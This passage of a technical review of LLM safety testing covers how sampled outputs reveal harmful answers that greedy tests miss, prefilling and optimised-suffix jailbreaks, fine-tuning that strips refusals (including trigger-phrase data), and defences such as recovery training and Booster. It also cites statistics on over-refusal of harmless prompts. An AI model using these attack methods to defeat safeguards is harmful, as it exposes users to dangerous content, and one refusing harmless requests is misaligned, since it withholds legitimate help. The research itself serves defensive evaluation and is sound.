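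Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. The Llama judge labeled 940 responses as refusals that Haiku labeled as compliance, while the reverse happened only six times. Overall, Haiku labeled 8.3% of responses as compliance, compared with 5.6% for the Llama judge. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

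The three-way labels also add to the instability. The flip rate averaged 24.9% across the four models. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced it to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance reduced it to 17.8%. The 11.4% figure is more relevant to a tester who cares only about full compliance.

Larsen is the sole author, and no human labelled the responses. Larsen also devised the keyword categories, because the combined dataset had no category labels. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check both. The finding that refusals vary between samples is well supported, since it holds for four models and under every change of scoring. The exact percentages are much less certain, and results from models of 7 to 12 billion parameters may not generalize well to the largest models.

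### The chance of at least one harmful response

For safety, it is more useful to know how often a harmful answer appears than how often the label changes. Let q be the *harmful mass* of a prompt, meaning the probability that one sampled response to it is harmful. One response is then safe with probability 1 − q. Separate draws don't influence one another, so k responses are all safe with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore

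P(at least one harmful response in k) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

In the three-response example, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 complied with probability 0.083. If the three kinds of response differ from the first token onward, greedy decoding always gives the curt refusal, so repeating a greedy test never reveals a compliant answer. Sixteen samples at temperature 1 contain at least one compliant answer with probability 1 − 0.917¹⁶, or about 75%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller values of q.

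| Harmful mass q | 1 sample | 5 samples | 16 samples | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 8.3% | 35% | 75% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4.9% | 15% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.16% | 1.0% | 63% |

The formula applies to a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts usually overestimates how many of them will produce a harmful answer. With an average harmful-answer rate of 2%, like PPO's on DataAdvisor, sixteen draws per prompt would produce at least one harmful answer on about 28% of prompts if every prompt carried the same risk, but on only 2% if the same few prompts always failed.

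In Larsen's data, the failures seem to be concentrated in a few prompts. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliant answer, and for these the median expected number of tries to get one was 2. That corresponds to a compliance rate of 50%, so on about half of these combinations the model complied at least half the time, though Larsen reads the result as a risk even on prompts that models usually refuse. Twenty samples also can't reveal much about rarer failures, because a model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try will give none in twenty tries 82% of the time.

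### Ten thousand samples per request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) looked for those rarer failures in a much larger experiment, which gave five models 313 harmful requests from another collection, StrongREJECT. For each request, it compared one greedy response with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

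| Model | Greedy, 1 response | Sampled, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were indistinguishable under greedy decoding. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

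With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes, but the Olmo result limits how much these mistakes can explain. Even if every harmful answer attributed to Olmo was a mistake, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, it would falsely flag about 18% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, far short of 74%. The judge could still make more mistakes on Llama's style of refusal, so checking the rarest cases by hand would help.

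These probabilities can be tiny for one user and still matter for a popular service. If a million people each send one request, and each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and there is a 63% chance of at least one.

### For and against greedy decoding

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical applications because decisions are most stable there. The argument is sound for a product that decodes greedily. If the greedy response to a request is a refusal, the harmful answers elsewhere in the distribution never reach the user. Testing such a product with greedy decoding also measures the behavior that users will see.

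Thinking Machines Lab makes a separate case for exact reproducibility. A developer who can't reproduce an answer will struggle to find out why the model gave it. Reproducibility can also help in training. In one reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities, and the reward eventually collapsed. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard correction for the mismatch.

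Joshi and colleagues reply that greedy tests give an illusion of robustness. If the greedy response is safe, the test records zero risk for that prompt whatever the value of q. They propose measuring the gap with an index, the share of the risk over k samples that a greedy test misses:

I(k) = [risk over k samples − greedy risk] / risk over k samples

In their results table, Llama 3.1 8B has a greedy risk of 6% and a risk of 32% over eight samples, which gives an index of 0.81. The caption refers to "our simulations", so these numbers illustrate the argument and should not be taken as measurements. The measurements by Angell and colleagues are better evidence for the central claim and support it strongly.

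The results don't support a further claim by Joshi and colleagues, that the models that look safest under greedy decoding can have the most hidden risk. Olmo and Phi-4 had the fewest failures both under greedy decoding and after 10,000 samples. The index makes safer models look worse here. It is 0.98 for Olmo and 0.83 for Llama 3.2 1B, although Llama gave at least one harmful answer to nearly every request. The index mainly shows how small the greedy risk is as a fraction of the total, which is a poor way to rank models by danger.

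Joshi and colleagues also treat a single sample (k = 1) as equivalent to greedy decoding, but the two can give very different results. A single sample at temperature 1 is harmful with probability q. Drawing one sample for each of 1,000 prompts therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average harmful mass, although each sample provides little information about its own prompt. Taking one greedy response per prompt does not estimate that average.

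Testing with one decoding rule and deploying with another is therefore a mistake. Joshi and colleagues describe temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 as typical of chat products, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose any setting. A greedy test is misleading when outputs are sampled, and later fine-tuning can widen the gap between its results and what users see. A product that always decodes greedily still gives every user the harmful answer if that is the greedy response.

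Tests that use sampling can also be reproducible. Joshi and colleagues accept that debugging software and auditing past behaviour require exact repetition. If the arithmetic is batch-invariant and the tester records the random seeds, a test with 10,000 samples per prompt should be as repeatable as one that uses greedy decoding.

### How many samples a safety test needs

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when a test pools several temperatures. Larsen based this on tests of Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama as judge. At temperature 1.0, one response matched the majority label of all five responses 90.3% of the time, and three matched it 94.8% of the time. Five matched it every time because the majority label came from those same five responses.

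Taking a majority vote over repeated samples helps to find a model's usual response, but not to catch a rare harmful one. If the probability of a harmful answer is 0.083, the majority label is almost certain to be "refuse" whether the tester draws three samples or a thousand. Ten samples would include at least one harmful answer 58% of the time, but a majority vote would discard it.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the tester needs (1 − q)ᵏ to be no more than 0.05. For small q, this means about 3/q samples:

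| Harmful mass to detect | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.083 | 35 |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

The same calculation shows that a clean result from a few samples is weak evidence of safety. If none of sixteen samples is harmful, the probability of a harmful response could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. With five samples, the limit is 45%.

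A tester who only wants the average rate of harmful answers should spread the samples over many prompts, with one or a few for each. Finding the prompts that only occasionally draw a harmful answer requires many samples of each prompt. At 3,000 samples per prompt, the StrongREJECT requests alone would need almost a million responses.

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, so that harmful answers become common. They sample from this version and then weight each harmful answer by how much less probable it is under the original:

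estimate of q = (1/k) × Σ h(y) × π(y) / s(y)

Here π is the original model, s is the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 draws and the unsafe version does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 500 times as probable under the unsafe version, its weight is 1/500. In 500 draws from the unsafe version, about 250 answers are harmful, and their weights add up to about 0.5. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.001, the correct value. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

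In practice the weights differ from one answer to the next, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used only 500 to 1,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

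Repeatedly sampling responses to one wording of a request doesn't show how a model responds to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful responses. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would respond harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A tester who drew 10,000 responses to the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful ones.

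They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for new subjects.

Developers' published safety figures are hard to interpret without the number of samples per prompt. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high harmless response rates on single requests but omits the number of responses sampled per request. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes an earlier Anthropic card that reports attack success over repeated attempts, but those attempts were adaptive, so they don't show how a model responds when someone resubmits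 the same prompt.

An overall harmless response rate doesn't determine how many prompts would produce a harmful answer under repeated sampling. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. If each prompt were sampled sixteen times, the share producing at least one harmful answer could range from 1.24%, if the same prompts fail every time, to about 18%, if every prompt is equally likely to fail.

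## Refusals decided in the first few tokens

A model that refuses a request under greedy decoding may still answer it once in a thousand samples. One likely reason is that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If a response opens with something other than the usual refusal phrase, the tuned model continues it much as an untuned model would. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this *shallow safety alignment*.

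### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their safety-tuned chat versions. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

Decoding may account for some of this uniformity. The experiments used top-p sampling with p = 0.6, which always picks a token whose probability is 0.6 or more. The trained distributions could therefore be broader than the 96% figures suggest.

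To find where the tuning had changed the models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer h to each instruction x. At each position k, they gave the chat model and the base model the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

D(k) = KL(π_aligned(· | x, h₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, h₍<k₎))

In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The chat and base models gave very different probabilities for how an answer would begin, but similar ones for how a harmful answer would continue once it had begun.

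The curve alone doesn't prove that safety tuning didn't affect the later tokens. Once a text is under way, the next token is often easy to predict, so any two models may agree more. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same decline in responses unrelated to safety.

*Prefilling* provides better evidence. The tester writes the first tokens of the response, and the model continues from there. The table shows how often the base models gave harmful answers when the response had to start with a refusal phrase.

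| Base model | No prefix | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

A few words made models without any safety tuning nearly as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without a prefix. Prefilling also worked in the other direction. After five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and after forty tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. (The judge, GPT-4, scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted.)

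### Why training stops at the opening

A model that always opens its refusals the same way has a narrow policy, even if the rest of the wording varies. It has learned to refuse from that opening and has had little training on responses that begin differently. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero by eliminating its first token. If that token did appear, the model would still produce the rest of the answer with certainty.

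Neither SFT nor RLHF normally corrects this. Writers of SFT demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and if it almost always opens with a refusal, it produces very few harmful openings to learn from. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in 10,000, a run with 100,000 samples contains about ten of them.

The KL-regularised optimum would not be shallow, because the formula for π* also applies to continuations of a fixed opening. Suppose that after five harmful tokens the reference model continues 98% of the time, with a reward of 0, and breaks off to refuse 2% of the time, with a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of refusing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it refuses 99.8% of the time. Shallow alignment is therefore better explained by training that never reached the optimum than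 by the optimum itself.

DPO trains on complete harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. But its loss depends only on the total change in a response's log-probability, so a large drop at the first token can be enough to reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 rejected responses in three models. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a version that trained in stages. Standard DPO evidently has some effect deep into a response, though less than the staged version, so training can be more or less shallow.

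### Training on recoveries

To make refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on responses that start badly and then return to a refusal. Each training example contains a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal from there. The training minimises

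α × E[−log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The second term is ordinary SFT on harmless instructions x′, with the model's own earlier responses y′ as targets, to keep its normal behaviour largely unchanged. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful instructions. They set k to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.

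| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst of many decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling results are the most impressive but the least surprising, since the test closely resembles the training. In the suffix attack, an algorithm searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Recovery training roughly halved the attack's success rate on HEx-PHI, which is useful but far from a full defence.

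The decoding test samples one response at each of many temperatures and cut-offs and keeps the most harmful, so it measures something close to the risk under repeated sampling. Recovery training can lower that risk even if responses open without a refusal just as often as before. For example, if one response in 1,000 opens without a refusal, and such openings lead to harm as often as the five-token prefills did, the probability of a harmful response is 0.001 × 0.421, or about 0.0004. At that rate, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one harmful response. After recovery training, the probability per response is 0.001 × 0.028, and the chance over 10,000 samples falls to 24%. A model's own rare openings may be easier or harder to recover from than the prefills, which were written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5.

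Recovery training lets the model refuse from more places in a response, but it isn't designed to add new kinds of refusal. The refusals used in training came from the Llama chat model itself, and Qi and colleagues didn't measure their diversity. Developers can also vary the harmful requests used in safety training, which studies have generally found improves refusals on unseen requests.

### Holding the early tokens in place

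If refusals depend on a few tokens, further training can undo them quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most from the original model's.

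Their second remedy therefore limits how far the early tokens can move. It replaces the usual fine-tuning loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)])

Here π_aligned is the chat model before the new fine-tuning, and each token position t has its own constraint strength βₜ. The gradient is that of ordinary SFT multiplied by a weight. If ρ is the factor by which fine-tuning has already raised the probability of the token, the weight is

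wₜ = 2 / (1 + ρ^βₜ)

At the start, ρ and the weight are both 1, so the first update is identical to ordinary SFT. Once a token has become 100 times as probable as before, its weight is 0.77 for βₜ = 0.1, 0.18 for βₜ = 0.5 and 0.0002 for βₜ = 2. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content freely but could hardly change how its responses began.

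They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (a *warm-up*), because early updates could otherwise break the refusals before the constraint took effect. The table gives the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning, with and without each component.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
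| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics (harmless) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the constraint. That is right for the harmful examples and the trigger phrase, but on the dialogue summaries nearly all of the improvement came from the warm-up, and the constraint alone had almost no effect. A developer who fine-tunes on harmless data might get most of the benefit from the warm-up alone.

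Placing the constraint on the early tokens matters. With βₜ = 0.1 at every position, the harmful examples still raised the rate to 86.2%. With βₜ = 2 at every position, the rate was only 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn, and its accuracy on the mathematics task was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary SFT. The graded version reached 37.4%, and Gemma lost no accuracy on that task.

The constraint is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The constraint also preserves the stock opening, so it protects a narrow refusal policy without broadening it.

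### What remains deeper in the response

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow refusals to the way language models generate text. Each new token has to fit those before it, so when a response starts harmfully, the consistent way to continue is also harmful. On this account, the weakness isn't confined to the opening, and training should teach models to recover at any point in a response.

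However, the network still encodes whether a response is harmful after the first few tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted, partway through a response, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless responses, and did so more clearly the further the response had gone. Activity at the ordinary words of the response gave a much weaker signal. Recovery training may therefore only need to teach the model to refuse using information it already has.

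*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead delays the decision by having the model write an assessment of the request before a token that states its decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The paper claims that this removes the single point of attack. But the fading suggests that the two versions would continue similarly after the decision, so forcing the model to decide to comply might work much as forcing the opening of an answer does in an ordinary chat model.

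### Reasoning models

Whether a reasoning model will refuse a harmful request can often be predicted before it has had time to think the request through. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal activity at the first thinking token. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, whereas the token itself predicted almost nothing.

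A classifier like this might be reading how dangerous the request looks, which isn't the same as a decision. A second experiment addresses this more directly. Ri and colleagues cut each passage of thinking off at various points, sampled eight final answers from each point and calculated

4q(1 − q)

where q here is the share of refusals among the eight. The value is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. By the time the model had written 20% of its thinking, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split gives. Most passages that seemed to change direction later on had no significant effect on the outcome.

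This is early, but a fifth of a long passage can be hundreds of tokens, which is more than "the first few tokens". The measure also starts from a fixed beginning, so it doesn't show whether two separate passages of thinking about the same request lead to the same decision. A reasoning model could decide early in each response and still refuse one user but answer another who makes the same request.

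In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds showed similar activity along directions associated with refusal while reading a harmful request, but this signal fell sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. Nearly all the reasoning models' responses began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in refusal.

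Forcing the thinking to begin with a single safety-related token cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. Longer prefixes weren't consistently better. The opening therefore has a causal effect in these models too, although the refusal signal dropped far less in the 7B model than in the 8B one.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found the drop at the opposite end. In the partially aligned reasoning models it examined, the refusal signal persisted through most of the thinking, then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. The two papers differ in their models and methods, so both may be right. In both, the signal drops where the model writes routine formatting, so those positions are worth checking first in a new model.

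### Three ways of training a refusal, compared inside the model

The depth of a refusal in the text is separate from how the network represents it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models with SFT, with ORPO and with "reasoning-augmented" SFT. In reasoning-augmented SFT, the responses explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering or refusing. At each layer, they calculated a *refusal direction*, the average internal activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

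In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, determines how a model computes a refusal.

The design doesn't support that conclusion well. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as SFT but differs in its training text, to which GPT-4o had added reasoning. ORPO uses a different loss, yet its refusal direction was closer to SFT's. If anything, the result suggests that the text mattered more than the objective. The different direction might also just reflect what the model is about to write, which is a reasoning passage after reasoning-augmented SFT and a refusal phrase after the other methods.

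ORPO's data differed as well. The two SFT versions learned from 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it, which can't have contained all the harmless ones. This makes the behavioural results hard to attribute to the objective:

| Model | Training | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, StrongREJECT | False refusal, XSTest |
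|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

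WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers throughout, but when Janiak and colleagues compared four preference methods on LLaMA-7B, it generalised worst. The larger share of safety data may explain the reversal.

The measurements are also noisy. Two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint, with greedy decoding and the same hardware and software, gave different decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The study looked at which network components produce a refusal, not at which response tokens depend on them, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes refusals less dependent on their opening.

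### Do deeper refusals cause more false refusals?

A model that has learned to stop partway through an answer and refuse might also cut off harmless answers that touch on something dangerous. Qi and colleagues report no test of this. Their recovery-trained model won 49.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 51.8% for the original model, but AlpacaEval is a weak test of false refusals.

Ri and colleagues tested nine other defences for reasoning models, and most reduced either compliance with harmful requests or false refusals while increasing the other. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safety reasoning, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised false refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Yang and colleagues developed a milder method that trains a single artificial token and inserts it just before the model's reasoning. In their 8B model, harmful answers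 on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2%, while errors on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. In the 7B model, XSTest errors rose from 13.2% to 37.2%.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding reasoning to the SFT data lowered false refusals in all three models and reduced harmful answers in five of six comparisons. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed refusals with unusual wording, but the reductions are large.

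Unlike these methods, recovery training teaches the model to refuse after text that is already harmful. False refusals should rise little if the model learns to respond to the harm itself, but they could rise a lot if it learns to respond to alarming words. Running XSTest on Qi and colleagues' model before and after recovery training, with the beginnings of harmless answers prefilled, would help to show which it learns.

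## Later fine-tuning: safe under greedy decoding, unsafe when sampled

Companies often fine-tune a safety-tuned model again to teach it a new task. Qi and colleagues showed that this extra training can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Some providers also let customers upload training examples, a few of which may be harmful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make refusals survive later training. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that models protected by one leading method, Booster, look safe under greedy decoding but become unsafe when their outputs are sampled.

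### Booster's training objective

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, modified the original safety tuning so that harmful training has less effect later. The developer needs two datasets, one pairing harmful requests with refusals and the other pairing them with harmful answers. If w stands for the model's weights, f(w) for the loss on the refusals and h(w) for the loss on the harmful answers, the training minimises

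f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The second h is the loss after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, with step length α. The bracket therefore measures how much that step would help the model learn harmful answers, and Booster trains the model to keep this gain small. Each update needs three gradient calculations instead of one, so safety tuning took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54. The provider runs safety tuning only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards.

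Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which one in ten was harmful and the rest came from a sentiment-classification task. The model with ordinary safety tuning gave harmful answers to 33.7% of harmful requests, compared with 8.3% for the model trained with Booster. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 75.3% and 50.9%, so Booster slows the damage but doesn't prevent it.

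### How refusals leak away

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* calls the problem *compliant leakage*. Harmful fine-tuning moves probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones, but a refusal token remains the most likely.

Suppose a protected model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal token 95% of the time and a compliant token 5% of the time. Later fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 55% and 45%. The table shows how often the response opens with the compliant token.

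| Decoding | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.1 | nearly 0% | 12% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.5% | 43% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5% | 45% |

A test with greedy decoding shows no change after the fine-tuning. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which Joshi and colleagues use in their safety tests, would have excluded the compliant token before the fine-tuning, because the refusal token alone had a probability above 0.9. After the fine-tuning, the refusal token's probability is below that threshold, so the compliant token can be sampled.

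A greedy test also does not show that the model is close to failing. Fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of refusal from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, which is 93% of the way to zero, where the greedy response flips.

According to the ICML paper, regularisers that work token by token and look only one step ahead can't detect this shift. Booster simulates a single step, whereas the fine-tuning run with 1,000 examples took about 2,000 steps. Averaging may also contribute, because a regulariser that tracks average loss would barely respond to the change that matters most, the rise in the probability of the compliant opening token. When that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the token's loss falls from 3.0 to 0.8, but the average loss over a 100-token harmful answer falls by only 0.022.

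The paper's remedy penalises the leakage directly throughout the later fine-tuning, and it consistently reduced harmful answers under sampling. But it loses Booster's main advantage, because the provider has to intervene in every fine-tuning job.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) changes the decoding instead. The software generates a greedy response and returns it if it begins as a refusal. Otherwise it discards that response and samples normally. In the example above, every user would get the refusal, even after the fine-tuning. The method stops working once the greedy response begins by complying. Also, if the greedy response wrongly refuses a harmless request, users can no longer get an answer by resampling.

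Checking how a response begins may also not be enough. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model still gave refusal openings a probability above 0.9, yet in 22 cases it began with a refusal and then produced harmful content. Qi and colleagues found the reverse in models without safety tuning, which usually kept refusing after a short refusal phrase. Harmful training can evidently leave the opening intact and change what follows, so testers need to judge whole responses as well as sample repeatedly.

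### Noise in safety scores after fine-tuning

Even a test that uses sampling can mislead if it relies on a single training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained on two public collections of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data (*epochs*). They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

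Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama's harmful-answer rate at temperature 0.7 ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models trained on the same data with the same settings. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

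Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but Mistral's hardly changed. Leakage could explain the Llama result, since sampling produces compliant answers that don't appear under greedy decoding. But the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so a researcher who ran only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give are for the versions without instruction tuning. This makes it harder to say how much safety the models lost, because those versions would have had few trained refusals to lose.

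Smaller tests are much noisier. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with Vaccine, an earlier method that trains a model to keep refusing while perturbations shift its internal activations. They tested each version on ten harmful prompts at temperature 0.7. Before harmful fine-tuning, all the versions refused every prompt. Afterwards, Booster alone refused 50%, Vaccine alone 30% and the combination 20%. But when they retrained and retested the combination with the same settings, it refused 40%.

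The two runs differ by only two responses, and Booster differs from the first run of the combination by only three. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison with Booster is statistically significant. With ten prompts, a measured refusal rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. They estimate that it would take about forty prompts per method to distinguish 50% from 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%.

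The comparison is also weak evidence about Booster as its developers designed it, because Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, whereas Huang and colleagues used 5. In the original experiments, raising λ from zero to 0.1 only reduced harmful answers from 27.0% to 25.6%. Other training settings differed too, so the figures don't transfer exactly, but the "Booster" model that Akram and colleagues tested may have been little more than an ordinary safety-tuned one. They didn't test an ordinary one for comparison.

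A defence's success can also depend on the training settings its developers happened to test. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over training settings for each pairing of a model with a type of tampering. They found that current defences built into the original safety tuning, the category that includes Booster, largely failed. Their test assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, which is harder to defend against than tampering through a fine-tuning service where the provider controls the training.

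### Keeping a model close to its safety-tuned version

A provider that controls the later training can regularise it towards the safety-tuned model. The most direct way is to add a KL penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

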